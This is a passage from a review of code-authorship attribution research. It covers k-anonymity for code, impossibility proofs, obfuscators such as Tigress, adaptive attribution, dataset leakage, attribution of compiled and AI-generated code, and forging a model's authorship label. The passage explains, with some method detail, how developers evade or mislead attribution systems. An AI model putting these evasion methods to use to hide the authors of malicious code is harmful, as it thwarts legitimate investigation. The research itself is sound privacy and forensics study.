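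Horlboge and colleagues' 2024 study assumes an investigator who has a list of suspects and code that each of them published under their real name. The investigator trains an attribution system on that code and can pursue as many of the top-ranked people as time allows. The developer publishes a program, such as a censorship-circumvention tool, under a pseudonym, without knowing how the system works or how far down the ranking the investigator will go. Even a low rank isn't safe, because an investigator who learns that protected developers usually rank below fifth can start at sixth, so the developer needs several other people to have the same score.

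### Equal scores

Horlboge and colleagues borrow the idea of k-anonymity from data protection. A medical record is k-anonymous if the details that could identify the patient fit at least $k$ people in the data. For code, let $g_y(x)$ again be the confidence score of candidate $y$ for program $x$, and let $y_s$ be the true author. The program is k-anonymous under this system if

$$g_{y_s}(x) = g_y(x) \quad \text{for at least } k-1 \text{ other candidates } y$$

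and if, in addition, no single candidate has the highest score. With four candidates at 0.25 each, a program is 4-anonymous. A random forest can produce such ties because it counts votes. A neural network computes its scores to many decimal places and almost never gives two people the same number.

The developer doesn't know which system the investigator uses, so a tie under one system isn't enough. Horlboge and colleagues therefore call a program universally k-anonymous if it is k-anonymous under every possible attribution method. They prove that no software can rewrite every program into a universally k-anonymous one.

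### The proof

Suppose such software $H$ exists. It takes a program $x$ and returns a program $H(x)$ that behaves the same way and is universally k-anonymous.

1. Take two programs with different text, $x_a$ by Alice and $x_b$ by Bob.
2. Suppose that they are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input, but that $H(x_a)$ and $H(x_b)$ differ somewhere. Call the difference $\delta$. It might be one line that appears only in Alice's version.
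3. Someone could then build an attribution method that looks only for $\delta$. If a file contains it, Alice gets a score of 1 and Bob 0, and otherwise the reverse. This method tells the two authors apart, which contradicts the assumption about $H$. So $H$ must turn equivalent programs into identical text.
4. Now suppose that $x_a$ and $x_b$ are not equivalent. $H$ preserves behaviour, so its two outputs also behave differently and can't have the same text.
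5. Together, these steps give

$$H(x_a) = H(x_b) \iff x_a \equiv x_b$$

Anyone could therefore test whether two programs are equivalent by running $H$ on both and comparing the outputs character by character. No program can test equivalence for every pair, so $H$ can't exist.

For the last step, Horlboge and colleagues cite *Well structured program equivalence is highly undecidable* (Goldblatt and Jackson, 2011). That paper is about logics for reasoning about programs whose individual statements can stand for anything, and its result is much stronger than the proof needs. The argument from Turing's theorem in the section on rewriting is enough.

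### Where the proof asks too much

The definition's weak point is the phrase "every possible attribution method". Horlboge and colleagues require only that a method always gives the same scores for the same file and does at least as well as guessing. If Alice and Bob wrote equally many files, a method that ignores the file and always gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.1 is right half the time, which is as good as guessing. It never produces a tie, so no program is universally anonymous under this definition, even if $H$ has turned Alice's and Bob's programs into the same text. The method in step 3 has the same flaw, because it gives somebody a score of 1 for every file. Taken literally, the definition is impossible to meet, for a reason unrelated to computability.

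A better requirement is that the rewritten program should not depend on which of several equivalent programs the developer started from. Step 3 arrives at this property, and steps 4 and 5 need only that. The repaired theorem then holds: no software can convert all programs to a standard text that is the same for all equivalent programs.

The repaired theorem has limited practical importance for a developer because it rules out only software that succeeds on every program. A tool that failed on one program in a million would be good enough for almost anyone. The requirement also covers only pairs of equivalent programs, and Bob has probably never written a program equivalent to Alice's proxy server. Even a perfect $H$ would leave clues to her identity in what the program does and how she designed it.

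### Programs for which it can work

The theorem also doesn't apply to some restricted sets of programs. Horlboge and colleagues mention that the set could be all the programs that solve one particular task. If only the inputs allowed by the task count, all these programs are equivalent, and $H$ can return the same model solution every time.

A general method also exists for circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, replace each circuit with the first one in dictionary order that has the same size and computes the same function, so equivalent circuits of equal size become identical. A computer can find that circuit because it can try every possible input, but this is far too slow to be practical. The `gcd` function from the first section takes two 32-bit numbers,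 so it has $2^{64}$ possible inputs. Comparing two versions of it on all of them would take about 585 years at a billion inputs per second.

Another approach is to use a weaker notion of equivalence. *On Propositional Program Equivalence* (Kappé, 2025) treats each statement as an unknown action and counts two programs as equivalent if they perform the same actions in the same order, whatever those actions are. So `if (b) e; else f;` is equivalent to `if (!b) f; else e;`, and a tree-walking program with three loops is equivalent to one with a single loop. For programs built from `if` and `while`, a computer can check this in time nearly proportional to their length. An anonymiser could therefore rewrite equivalent programs into the same form. This would remove some habits of control flow but leave names, types and library calls unchanged. Changes to these made up most of the rewrites that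 misled the two older systems.

Cryptographers have found a way around the demand for identical text. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program reveal only its inputs and outputs, and proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator $O$ meets this goal if, for any two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the same size $k$ that compute the same function, and for any efficient algorithm $D$,

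$$|\Pr[D(O(C_1))=1] - \Pr[D(O(C_2))=1]| \le \alpha(k)$$

where $\alpha(k)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $k$. $O$ makes random choices, so its outputs for the two circuits don't have to be identical, only too similar for a computer to tell apart in a reasonable time. Every practical attribution system is an efficient algorithm, even one that an investigator has retrained on obfuscated code. If Alice and Bob wrote circuits of the same size for the same function, no such system could tell whose circuit $O$ had started from.

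*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) shows how to build such an obfuscator if four assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems hold. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) studies a version for programs with inputs of any length. Its guarantee covers only pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in one particular formal system, so it doesn't conflict with the undecidability result.

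None of this is usable for real software yet. The 2026 roadmap for *Machina iO*, PSE's project to make the technique practical, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more as a goal that is 10% complete. A proxy server processes far more than 64 bits in a single network packet.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the developer knows the investigator's system. The developer can then try safe rewrites one after another and check the scores, as in the tree search, but aim for tied scores instead of a wrong name.

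### Scores that are nearly equal

Exact ties cannot be achieved in most cases, so Horlboge and colleagues relax the requirement. The set $N_k$ contains the $k$ scores closest to the true author's, including the true author's own. A program is k-uncertain if the largest and smallest scores in $N_k$ differ by at most a small number $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the scores are all equal, as k-anonymity requires.

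Instead of choosing $\varepsilon$ in advance, they measure the gap and turn it into an uncertainty score:

$$u_k = 1 - (\max N_k - \min N_k)$$

The score is 1 if the true author is tied with $k-1$ others and falls towards 0 as the author stands out more. The paper's example has four candidates with scores of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, and here $k=3$.

- If the first candidate is the true author, the three closest scores are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and $u_3 = 1-(0.8-0.1) = 0.3$.
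- If the second candidate is the true author, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, because 0.0 is closer to 0.1 than 0.8 is. Then $u_3 = 1-(0.1-0.0) = 0.9$.

The classifier attributes Alice's code to Bob, by 51 votes to 49, but her uncertainty score depends on $k$. With $k=2$, the gap is 2 votes out of 300 and the score is 0.99. With $k=3$, the set also includes someone with a single vote, and the score falls to 0.83. The larger $k$ shows that Alice is poorly hidden, because Bob is the only other programmer with about as many votes.

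Horlboge and colleagues use $1 - 1/n$ as the threshold for a high enough score, where $n$ is the number of candidates. They call it a heuristic, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose there are 30 candidates, and the true author scores 0.060 while the other 29 score about 0.032 each. With $k=5$ the uncertainty score is 0.97, just above the threshold of 0.967. The program passes, although the system has attributed it to the right person, who has nearly twice anyone else's score.

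The uncertainty score also isn't comparable between classifiers. On unprotected contest code, the 2015 random forest identified 68.8% of authors and the 2018 network 75.4%, but their average uncertainty scores were 0.84 and 0.26. The forest splits its votes among many authors even when it is right, while the network is usually very confident. Across 144 sets of results, the score correlated less with accuracy and three ranking measures (0.50 to 0.64) than those four measures did with each other (0.76 to nearly 1). The score therefore measures something the others don't, but this doesn't show that it measures anonymity.

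### Four disguises against an unsuspecting investigator

Horlboge and colleagues tested four ways of hiding style on two collections of C code. One has 240 Code Jam files by 30 people who all solved the same eight tasks. The other has 1,284 files by 81 GitHub developers, with one repository per developer set aside for testing. The researchers removed comments, expanded macros and standardised the layout before training, and set $k$ to 5 throughout.

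Their normaliser applies 13 rules to every file. It renames variables to `var_0`, `var_1` and so on, turns `a += 2` into `a = a + 2`, replaces `switch` with a chain of `if` statements, and uses fewer number types. The style imitation is the tree search of Quiring and colleagues. Stunnix and Tigress are the two obfuscators that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried in 2015.

They ran each disguise against systems trained only on unaltered code, and then against adaptive attribution, in which the investigator expects a disguise and trains for it. The last two columns give accuracy under adaptive attribution:

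| Disguise | Unaware system, contest code | Unaware system, GitHub code | Adaptive, contest code | Adaptive, GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | less accurate | slightly less accurate | above 50% | above 30% |
| Style imitation | less accurate | no protection | above 50% | above 30% |
| Stunnix | less accurate | a few points less accurate | above 50% | above 30% |
| Tigress | no better than guessing | no better than guessing | at most 25% | at most 8% |

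Guessing would be right about 3% of the time on the contest code and 1% on the GitHub code.

The imitation probably didn't help on GitHub because a typical project file has few of the constructs that the transformers look for, such as code that reads test cases from standard input.

On the contest files, imitation misled the unaware systems more reliably than normalisation did, but normalisation had better uncertainty scores. Imitation changes the top-ranked name, but the true author's score often still stands out. The normaliser makes the same changes to everybody's code, so the true author stands out less. A developer who compared the two methods only by evasion rate would choose imitation, even though it hides the author less well.

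Of the disguises, only Tigress passed the threshold, with average uncertainty scores above 0.97 on the contest files and above 0.99 on the GitHub files.

### When the investigator expects a disguise

Anyone can download an obfuscator or a published style-imitation tool. An investigator who suspects that a developer used the obfuscator Tigress can run it on every suspect's known code and train on the obfuscated versions. The developer can't change the disguise on code that is already public, so an investigator can analyze the same file years later with a better system.

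A reader might not notice that code has been normalised or made to imitate another programmer's style, so for these cases Horlboge and colleagues trained on both the original and the rewritten version of each file. This is similar to RoPGen's training, but simpler. Obfuscation is easy to spot, so for that case they trained on obfuscated files only.

This removed most of the protection. In some cases the systems became more accurate than they had been on undisguised code, as the 2018 network did with RoPGen.

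The test set for normalisation and imitation also contained both the original and disguised versions of every file, so an average above 50% could combine, say, 69% on the originals with 35% on the disguised files. The results show that an investigator can prepare for these disguises without losing much accuracy overall, but they don't measure the risk to someone who has used one. The Tigress figures don't have this problem.

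Tigress cut accuracy to 25% or less. But 25% among 30 people is still more than seven times the rate expected from guessing, and 8% among 81 people is more than six times that rate. The average uncertainty score for code rewritten by Tigress passed the threshold in only one of four cases, the 2015 forest on GitHub code.

The averages also hide how unevenly the disguises protected people. On the contest files, the forest couldn't identify 40% to 60% of the authors well. With the network, they fell into two groups, one well hidden and the other perfectly identifiable. A developer can't know in advance which group they would be in.

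Ordinary tools give a similar result in Python. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* (2024) tested 59 Code Jam contestants and retrained the attribution system for each kind of rewriting. Accuracy was 67.9% on the original files, 52.7% after an automatic formatter standardised the layout, and 50.0% after a minifier shortened names and removed unneeded characters. Random guessing would score 1.7%. The test set had only two files per person, so the difference between formatting and minifying is about three files. A system that ignored layout scored 51.0% on the originals. Formatting and minifying therefore removed roughly what layout and other surface details had contributed, and left the structure of the code as evidence.

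### What the disguises left behind

Horlboge and colleagues used two methods to find out what still identified programmers. For lightly changed code, they traced the classifier's decision back to individual features and highlighted the matching parts of the file. Highlighting doesn't help with code obfuscated with Tigress, because nobody can read it, so they removed one line or one group of related statements from the original program, obfuscated the rest, and measured how far the true author's score fell. A large fall means the removed part had helped to identify the author even after obfuscation.

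Four kinds of clue kept appearing.

The normaliser and the imitation leave text strings unchanged. Stunnix rewrites them as hexadecimal escapes, so `"%d"` becomes `"\x25\x64"`, but it always encodes a given string the same way. Tigress builds strings while the program runs, and longer strings need longer routines.

The normaliser and Stunnix leave the `#include` lines alone. The imitation can add some, but it has to keep those the program needs. Tigress copies the contents of each included file into the program, which makes the program much harder for a person to read. But a classifier can use the copied text just as well as the original line.

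The imitation replaces some library functions with equivalent ones but leaves most calls unchanged. Tigress hides a function's name by calling it through its address in memory, but it still has to state the types of the arguments. `abs`, which removes a minus sign, and `close`, which closes a file, both take an `int` and return an `int`, so their types wouldn't distinguish them. But Tigress also copies the argument's name from the system's header files, and that name is `__x` for `abs` and `filedes` for `close`.

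**Structure.** All the tools except Tigress keep the overall organisation of the program.

Horlboge and colleagues then changed Tigress's output to remove these clues. They padded all strings to a minimum length, included every C standard library header, and added at least one call to every library function that appeared in the data. They also deleted the argument names and some empty functions that Tigress had inserted. After each change, they checked what the systems still recognised and adjusted the code again.

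In the end, even adaptive attribution did little better than guessing on the contest files:

| System | Accuracy on unprotected code | Accuracy after removing the clues | Uncertainty score after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 forest | 68.8% | 7.1% | 0.969 |
| 2018 network | 75.4% | 5.8% | 0.938 |

The accuracies correspond to 17 and 14 correct attributions out of 240 files, where guessing would get about 8. The forest's uncertainty score just passes the threshold, and the network's does not.

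A real developer can't repeat this, and Horlboge and colleagues warn against reading it as a defeat of attribution. They could query both attribution systems after every change, and they knew every library function that any of the 30 candidates had used. They also tuned the changes on the same files they used to measure success, so the result may not carry over even to other contest programs. A developer hiding from a government has neither its software nor its list of suspects. The experiment does show that the remaining clues are specific and that a tool can remove them, so better protection is a reasonable research goal.

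### What evasion gives a developer who needs protection

Evasion helps against someone who runs a standard attribution system on unaltered training data and acts only on the top-ranked name. It may be enough to get past a university's automatic check of thousands of assignments, but it doesn't protect a developer from an investigator who has time, a short list of suspects and a reason to expect a disguise.

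Such a developer is more exposed than the accuracy on single files suggests, because an investigator can combine the evidence from all the files in a project. Suppose a system names the right person among 81 for only 8% of files, as with Tigress, and a project has 40 files. The true author would come first about three times, and each of the others about once in every two such projects. In practice, the correct attributions are probably concentrated on a few recognisable people, who would come first far more often, while others might never come first.

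Investigators also have evidence besides style. Equal scores for five people do little to protect the programmer if only one of them speaks the language of the program's documentation or was awake when the changes appeared. Researchers on medical data found the same weakness in k-anonymity and proposed stricter versions, but Horlboge and colleagues conclude that these don't help with code, because even basic k-anonymity is unachievable when the attribution method is unknown. A tie also puts the other four at risk if the authorities are willing to arrest all five.

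Heavy obfuscation hides more than any other disguise tested, but it defeats the purpose of publishing source code. Users of a censorship-circumvention tool want to check that it doesn't spy on them, and other developers need readable code to maintain it.

Releasing only the compiled program has the same drawback for users and isn't a complete disguise either. Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, repeated an experiment on compiled contest programs that had reported 96% accuracy with 100 authors, and got about 63%. Part of the accuracy came from accidents, such as the software misreading data in the files as program instructions. Correcting this in a test with 20 authors lowered accuracy from 82% to 68%. Another accidental clue is the name of the source file, which common compilers write into the program. A file called `alice_proxy.c` can therefore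 expose a developer in hiding without any analysis of style.

The most effective protection may be to keep the investigator from getting training data. A system can attribute code only to people whose code it was trained on, so a developer who has never published under their real name isn't among its candidates. For a developer with years of public repositories, deleting them doesn't remove the copies that other people have already made.

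## How accurate attribution is when nobody is cheating

An attribution system can also name the wrong person when nobody has disguised their code. Adversarial training doesn't fix this, because it trains a system to ignore deliberate rewrites. These errors also affect far more people than the attacks do, since few developers will ever use a tree search to disguise their code, but many write it inside a large project, in a house style, with colleagues and an AI assistant.

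### Contest code and project code

Before testing any protection tools, Horlboge and colleagues measured how well the 2015 random forest and the 2018 network identified who wrote unmodified C files from the contest and GitHub collections described in the previous section. For each GitHub developer, the test files came from a repository left out of the training data.

Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022 with a method based on syntax trees. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* gives their results:

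| System | Contest code | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 forest | 68.8% of files (30 authors) | 28.4% (81 authors) |
| 2018 network | 75.4% (30 authors) | 34.6% (81 authors) |
| Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues | 95% (100 authors) | 60% (100 authors) |

On GitHub, the two older systems named the wrong developer for 65% to 72% of the files. They still did more than 20 times better than guessing, as they had on the contest files. An investigator can therefore use them to shorten a list of suspects, which is a risk for a developer trying to stay anonymous, even though the person they name is usually not the author.

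The number of candidates explains only part of the drop. Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues saw accuracy fall 35 points even though both of their collections had 100 authors. Horlboge and colleagues blame the variety of real projects, whose files differ in purpose as well as in style.

Accuracy also varies a lot within contest code. The same two systems recognised about 90% and 88% of files by 204 C++ programmers, but did worse on C files even with a seventh as many candidates. Horlboge and colleagues attribute this to the smaller variety of C and to their removal of comments and layout. Python contest code is harder still for the 2015 method, which identified 53.91% of files by 229 authors. An accuracy figure for code stylometry therefore means little without the language and the type of program.

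### Near-perfect scores on GitHub

Fine-tuned language models seem to have solved attribution when nobody is cheating. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, seven of them identified the right author for 94% to 96% of C files by 66 GitHub developers and 98% to 100% of Java files by 39. These models are much stronger than the systems from 2015 and 2018, but their test was also much easier.

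Dipongkor and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the files into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. They describe no step that kept files from the same repository together. Suppose Alice has a project with five files. If the split is random, the chance that none of the other four is in the training data when the fifth is tested is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000, so the system has almost always been trained on other files from the same project.

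That helps because files in one project share things that have little to do with their author's habits. They include the same headers, call the same helper functions and may start every function name with the same prefix. If Alice's proxy server uses the prefix `px_`, a classifier can learn that `px_` means Alice. It will then do very well on the rest of the proxy server, but the prefix won't help it recognize her next program. A copyright notice with her name in it would be even easier to learn from, and Dipongkor and colleagues kept the comments.

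The record of the 2018 network suggests that the split matters. Li and colleagues tested it for RoPGen on four collections, two of which were slightly larger versions of these GitHub sets, and it averaged 88.8%. Had it scored only 35% on one of them, as it did on Horlboge and colleagues' files, the average could not have exceeded

$$\frac{35+100+100+100}{4} \approx 84\%.$$

The same network, without pre-training, did far better on these GitHub files than on Horlboge and colleagues' files. The two GitHub collections differ in ways other than shared project code, and nobody has shown that shared code accounts for the whole gap. Running the language models again with whole repositories held out would settle whether it does.

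Until then, the scores near 100% apply only to a narrow case, in which someone finds a stray file from a project that the system already has code from. They are little guide to how well attribution would identify a developer who starts a new project under a pseudonym, which is the main concern in most discussions of attribution.

### Templates that contestants reuse

Contest data have a similar problem. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked at what the 2015 and 2018 systems had learned from Code Jam. Many contestants begin every solution by pasting in a personal template of macros, type abbreviations and functions. Each program uses only part of the template, but all of it stays in the file, and the classifiers relied on it.

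When Arp and colleagues deleted unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by nearly half. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy fell by only a few points. The files therefore contain other evidence of authorship, but the original classifiers made little use of it because the template code was easier to learn.

A personal template is a real habit, so it is reasonable to identify a contestant by it. But few people paste 40 lines of contest macros into a library they maintain at work. Arp and colleagues' finding helps to explain why a system can be right nine times out of ten on contest code and then fail on ordinary code by similar programmers.

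### Short files and standard solutions

LeetCode gives its users the outline of a function to fill in, which leaves little room for a template. Dipongkor and colleagues' models did much worse there than on contest code, and the length of a file made a large difference. These are the fuller results for DeepSeek-Coder:

| Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| up to 50 | 50% |
| 51–100 | 63% |
| 101–200 | 73% |
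| 201–500 | 76% |
| 501–1,000 | 82% |

Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that larger models need at least 200 tokens for a reliable attribution. In the table, accuracy rises gradually with no threshold at 200, and 76% among 198 people is hardly reliable. The recommendation still gives a sense of scale. The recursive `gcd` function at the start of this report has 30 tokens by a compiler's count, so a snippet from a bug report or forum post will usually fall far short of 200.

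Short programs are also more alike. One of the tasks that the models got wrong most often asks whether a number is a power of two. A loop can divide the number by two until it reaches 1, but most users prefer a faster solution that fits on one line:

```cpp
return n > 0 && (n & (n - 1)) == 0;
```

In binary, a power of two has a single 1, and subtracting 1 turns that digit into 0 and every digit after it into 1. For example, 8 is 1000 and 7 is 0111. They have no 1 in the same position, so `&` returns zero. A programmer who knows this trick has almost no choices left in writing it, except perhaps where to put the spaces.

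To measure how far authors overlap, Dipongkor and colleagues compared two sets of similarities, one between files by the same person and one between files by different people. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of these similarities and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac12 KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 KL(Q\,\|\,M),$$

where $KL$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For DeepSeek-Coder it was 0.99 on the GitHub Java files and 0.67 on LeetCode. On the files that the models got wrong, it was 0.016.

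The last figure is less informative than it looks. A system attributes a file to the wrong author because the file resembles that author's work, so the two distributions are bound to overlap on the misattributed files. The comparison between GitHub and LeetCode is more useful, although the shared project code discussed above would also raise the GitHub figure.

### Formatters, time and co-authors

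Many developers run a formatter every time they save a file, which removes part of their style even when they aren't trying to hide it. In the Python experiment in *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification*, the popular formatter Black cut attribution accuracy from 68% to 53%, and a minifier cut it to 50%. Accuracy may fall by a similar amount for a team that runs Black on every change.

A project's coding rules may affect attribution through more than formatting. The same article describes work by Kurtukova and colleagues, who found it harder to recognise developers in projects with strict coding guidelines, such as the Linux kernel. That comparison mixes the effect of the rules with other differences between the projects. The formatting experiment avoids this problem because it compared the same files by the same people before and after formatting.

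Style also changes as people learn. A random split hides this because it trains on files written both before and after the test file, whereas an investigator has whatever code a suspect has published, which may be years old. *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy fell as more time passed between the training code and the test code. Its systems reached 98% accuracy on curated collections, but *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did much worse on realistic ones.

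A file in a shared project can have several authors. One person may write a function, a second may fix a bug in it and a third may rename its variables. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2019) applied the 2015 method to fragments by single contributors. The fragments averaged 4.9 lines, compared with about 70 for the files in the 2015 study, and accuracy was 48.8%. Horlboge and colleagues give 61% as the best result for fragments of real-world code, with 104 programmers.

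Dauber and colleagues also found that attribution becomes far more accurate when an investigator knows that many fragments come from one account and averages the scores over all of them. The owner of a pseudonymous account with hundreds of small contributions may therefore be easier to identify than the author of a single anonymous file. The method depends on one person having written everything under the account, which is not the case if a team shares it or an intruder has taken it over.

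### Compiled programs

Someone who finds malware usually has only the compiled program. Although a compiler discards comments, layout and most names, and may merge functions or unroll loops, Caliskan and colleagues reported in 2018 that they could identify the programmer from compiled code with 96% accuracy. Ali and colleagues got only 63% with the same tools, and traced much of that accuracy to errors in the tools.

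The problem came mainly from ndisasm, a program that translates machine code back into readable instructions. It doesn't distinguish between the code and the data in an executable file. Ali and colleagues describe a program that stores the constant `0x1234567890abcdef` in a variable. ndisasm interprets the bytes of that number as an addition, an interrupt, a jump and two other instructions, none of which the program contains. The attribution system then counts these instructions as features of the author's style.

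Ali and colleagues looked at the most influential features for ten authors, five whom the system had identified with the highest confidence and five whom it had misidentified. Of the 33 features that came from ndisasm, 29 were errors of this kind. Thirteen of those came from miscellaneous names in the file's symbol table, and six came from the name of the source file. File names in this data set contained the contestant's username, so the system was picking up the author's identity from the file name.

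A test with compiler optimisation confirms the diagnosis. Optimisation rewrites a program's instructions but leaves most of its data alone. If the system were reading code, optimisation should confuse it. These are the accuracies with 20 authors, first with ndisasm reading the whole file and then with ndisasm limited to the part that holds code:

| Optimisation level | ndisasm reads everything | ndisasm reads only code |
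|---|---|---|
| none | 81.6% | 68.2% |
| `-O1` | 80.7% | 57.4% |
| `-O2` | 79.1% | 54.2% |
| `-O3` | 80.1% | 54.0% |

Optimisation made almost no difference in the first column but lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in the second. Caliskan and colleagues also reported accuracy between 89% and 96% on optimised programs, but this may largely reflect data that survived compilation rather than the programmers' style.

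The gap between 96% and 63% doesn't cleanly measure the original study's error, because Ali and colleagues didn't have its data and may have used different authors and tasks. They also kept 200 features instead of 53, because 53 did worse. With 20 authors, accuracy ranged from 70% to 89% depending on who was in the sample, and was as low as 50% in one split. This variation makes average accuracy a poor guide to how far to trust the system on a particular program.

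Some of the misread data is also legitimate evidence. If a programmer always names the output file `0.out`, an analyst may fairly use that habit. But the analyst should know that the match rests on a file name, which anybody can choose, and not on how the person writes code.

Ali and colleagues review two other studies of compiled code whose results were closer to their own. Rosenblum and colleagues reached 81% with 10 authors and 51% with 200. To allow for programs with several authors, Meng attributed each basic block, a run of instructions without jumps, separately. He got 52% right with 282 authors, which is remarkable for such small pieces of code. Binaries that Meng and colleagues deliberately altered to mislead such classifiers evaded them 96% of the time.

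### Code written with an AI assistant

All of these experiments assume that a person wrote the code. That assumption no longer holds when a developer uses an AI coding assistant, and how much personal style remains probably depends on how they use it. A developer who accepts a suggestion for the end of a line still decides how to divide the program into functions, while one who describes a function in English and pastes in the answer decides what the function should do but not how to write it.

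Park, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of LLM-Paraphrased Code and Identification of the Responsible LLM*, measured how style changes when a model rewrites a whole file. They collected 4,271 files from GitHub repositories created in 2019, before such models were available, and had four models paraphrase each one. They compared ten features of the originals and the paraphrases, including naming consistency, function length and the share of lines that are comments.

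Comments changed by far the most, as measured by the F-statistic, which is large when two groups differ by much more than the files within each group do. For Java it was 689 for the share of comments and 21 for the next feature, the consistency of variable names. For Python the two highest values were 574 and 70. People differ a great deal in how much they comment, but the models followed a regular pattern, so commenting habits no longer separate two programmers who use the same assistant.

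The study probably overstates the change, because Park and colleagues discarded the quarter of the pairs in which the paraphrase was most similar to the original. It also can't show whether the original author remains recognisable, because it tested matching paraphrases with their originals rather than recognising the same person in another program. Their system matched them well, with F1 scores of 88 to 93 out of 100, but the wrong answers were unrelated programs. Comparing syntax trees without considering style worked almost as well on three of the four languages.

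The closest evidence on authorship comes from the rewriting attacks on code models, in which a single change by GPT-4o left most attributions unchanged. This suggests that light editing by a model preserves much of a programmer's style. None of these studies tested the common case of a developer who wrote their earlier code themselves but now has an AI assistant write half of it.

Detectors that separate human from machine code struggle with code that mixes the two. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million code samples by people and 77 models, and trained detectors to sort them into four classes: human, machine, mixed, and machine code designed to look human. The best detector, a fine-tuned language model called ModernBERT, labelled 58% of the mixed code as fully machine-generated and only 39% as mixed. It also wrongly classified 23% of the purely human code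 as involving a model.

The first error depends partly on definition. Most of the mistakes were on a collection of human programs that Llama 3.3 had completely rewritten. Orel and colleagues count these as mixed because a person wrote the first version, but a detector that sees only the final text may be right that a model wrote every line. The second error is harder to excuse because the people concerned had used no model.

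### Which model wrote it

If an assistant replaces the programmer's habits with its own, the code may still identify the assistant. That would help a company that wants to know which tool introduced a vulnerability, or whether its staff use one it has banned. Four recent studies of code report very different success:

| Study | Code | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues, 2025 | C | 5 models | 95.4% accuracy |
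| Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025 | JavaScript | 20 models | 88.5% accuracy |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | C, Go, Java and Python | 4 models | 92.7% accuracy |
| Orel and colleagues, 2026 | nine languages | 11 families of models, and humans | 32.8 macro-F1 |

The first result comes from *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* by Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues (2025). They wrote 300 task templates and filled them in with different details to make 4,000 tasks, or about 13 similar tasks per template. They gave each task to eight models, trained on 80% of the resulting programs and tested on the rest. They describe no step to keep tasks from the same template together in either the training or the test set. Tihanyi and colleagues gave each model the same 250 tasks ten times, and also used an 80/20 split in their test with five models.

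This resembles the problem with repositories. If the training data contain GPT-4.1's program for sorting 10 numbers, it is easy to recognise its program for sorting 12. The ten JavaScript programs that one model wrote for a task had a typical similarity of 0.40 on a measure of how data moves through a program, compared with 0.19 for programs by different models.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, avoided this by testing on 228 LeetCode tasks that didn't occur in the training data. Their method tries to separate what a program does from which model wrote it. A language model turns each program into a vector $h_{base}$. A small network learns to extract a part $h_{com}$ that is as similar as possible for all solutions to the same task, and the system subtracts it:

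$$h_{spec} = h_{base} - h_{com}$$

The classifier uses only what remains after the subtraction, which should depend on the model and not on the task. Subtraction contributed little. On Java, the system was right 93.2% of the time with it and 92.7% when it used $h_{base}$ directly, so most of the information that distinguishes the models was already in $h_{base}$. In the Java code, for instance, Claude tended to use longer names, and DeepSeek and Qwen more often wrote names like `max_value`, which don't follow Java convention.

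Comments made the models easier to identify, raising accuracy from 92.7% to 98.4%. The effect was largest when Guo and colleagues trained their system on C, Go and Java and tested it on Python. In that test, comments raised accuracy from 69.7% to 93.5%, presumably because a model writes the same kind of English in every programming language.

Attribution therefore works well even on new tasks when the candidates are a few known models given the same kind of task in the same way. Orel and colleagues tested conditions closer to an investigation, with 77 models from 11 families and code from several sources. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which averages a score over all classes. Each class's score combines how often the detector recognizes code from that class and how often it is right when it names that class. ModernBERT scored 32.8 out of 100, compared with 5.7 for random guessing.

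ModernBERT recognised 81% of the code by OpenAI's models, of which the data contained only two, but 7% of the code by DeepSeek's. It mistook nearly half of the code by StarCoder models, which were trained mainly on open-source projects, for human work. Models missing from the training data were the hardest to identify. The detectors' average score was 14.9 for known models but 4.6, no better than guessing, for new members of known families.

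A stronger detector would raise these numbers, since Orel and colleagues weren't trying to build the best possible one, but the trouble with unseen models will remain. Companies replace their models every few months, and most of the ones in these studies already have successors. An attribution system for models therefore needs new training data with every release, whereas a programmer's habits change slowly.

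### Forging a model's label

The best test of whether someone can get work falsely attributed to a chosen model used text, not code. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents. Classifiers trained on such summaries identified the right model 85.9% of the time. The researchers then attempted impersonation by rewriting one model's summary so that the classifiers would attribute it to another model of their choice.

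As in the attacks on code without access to the scores, they trained a substitute on their own data. They collected instructions that push a text from one model's style towards another's. To make a GPT summary look like Gemini's, for example, one instruction adds words such as "this" and "also", and another splits long sentences. A language model followed these instructions to produce several rewrites $c$ of each summary, and the substitute scored each one by

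$$m(c) = p(T \mid c) - \max_{y\neq T} p(y \mid c),$$

the probability of the target model $T$ minus that of its strongest rival. The researchers used the winning rewrites to train a small model that does the job in one step.

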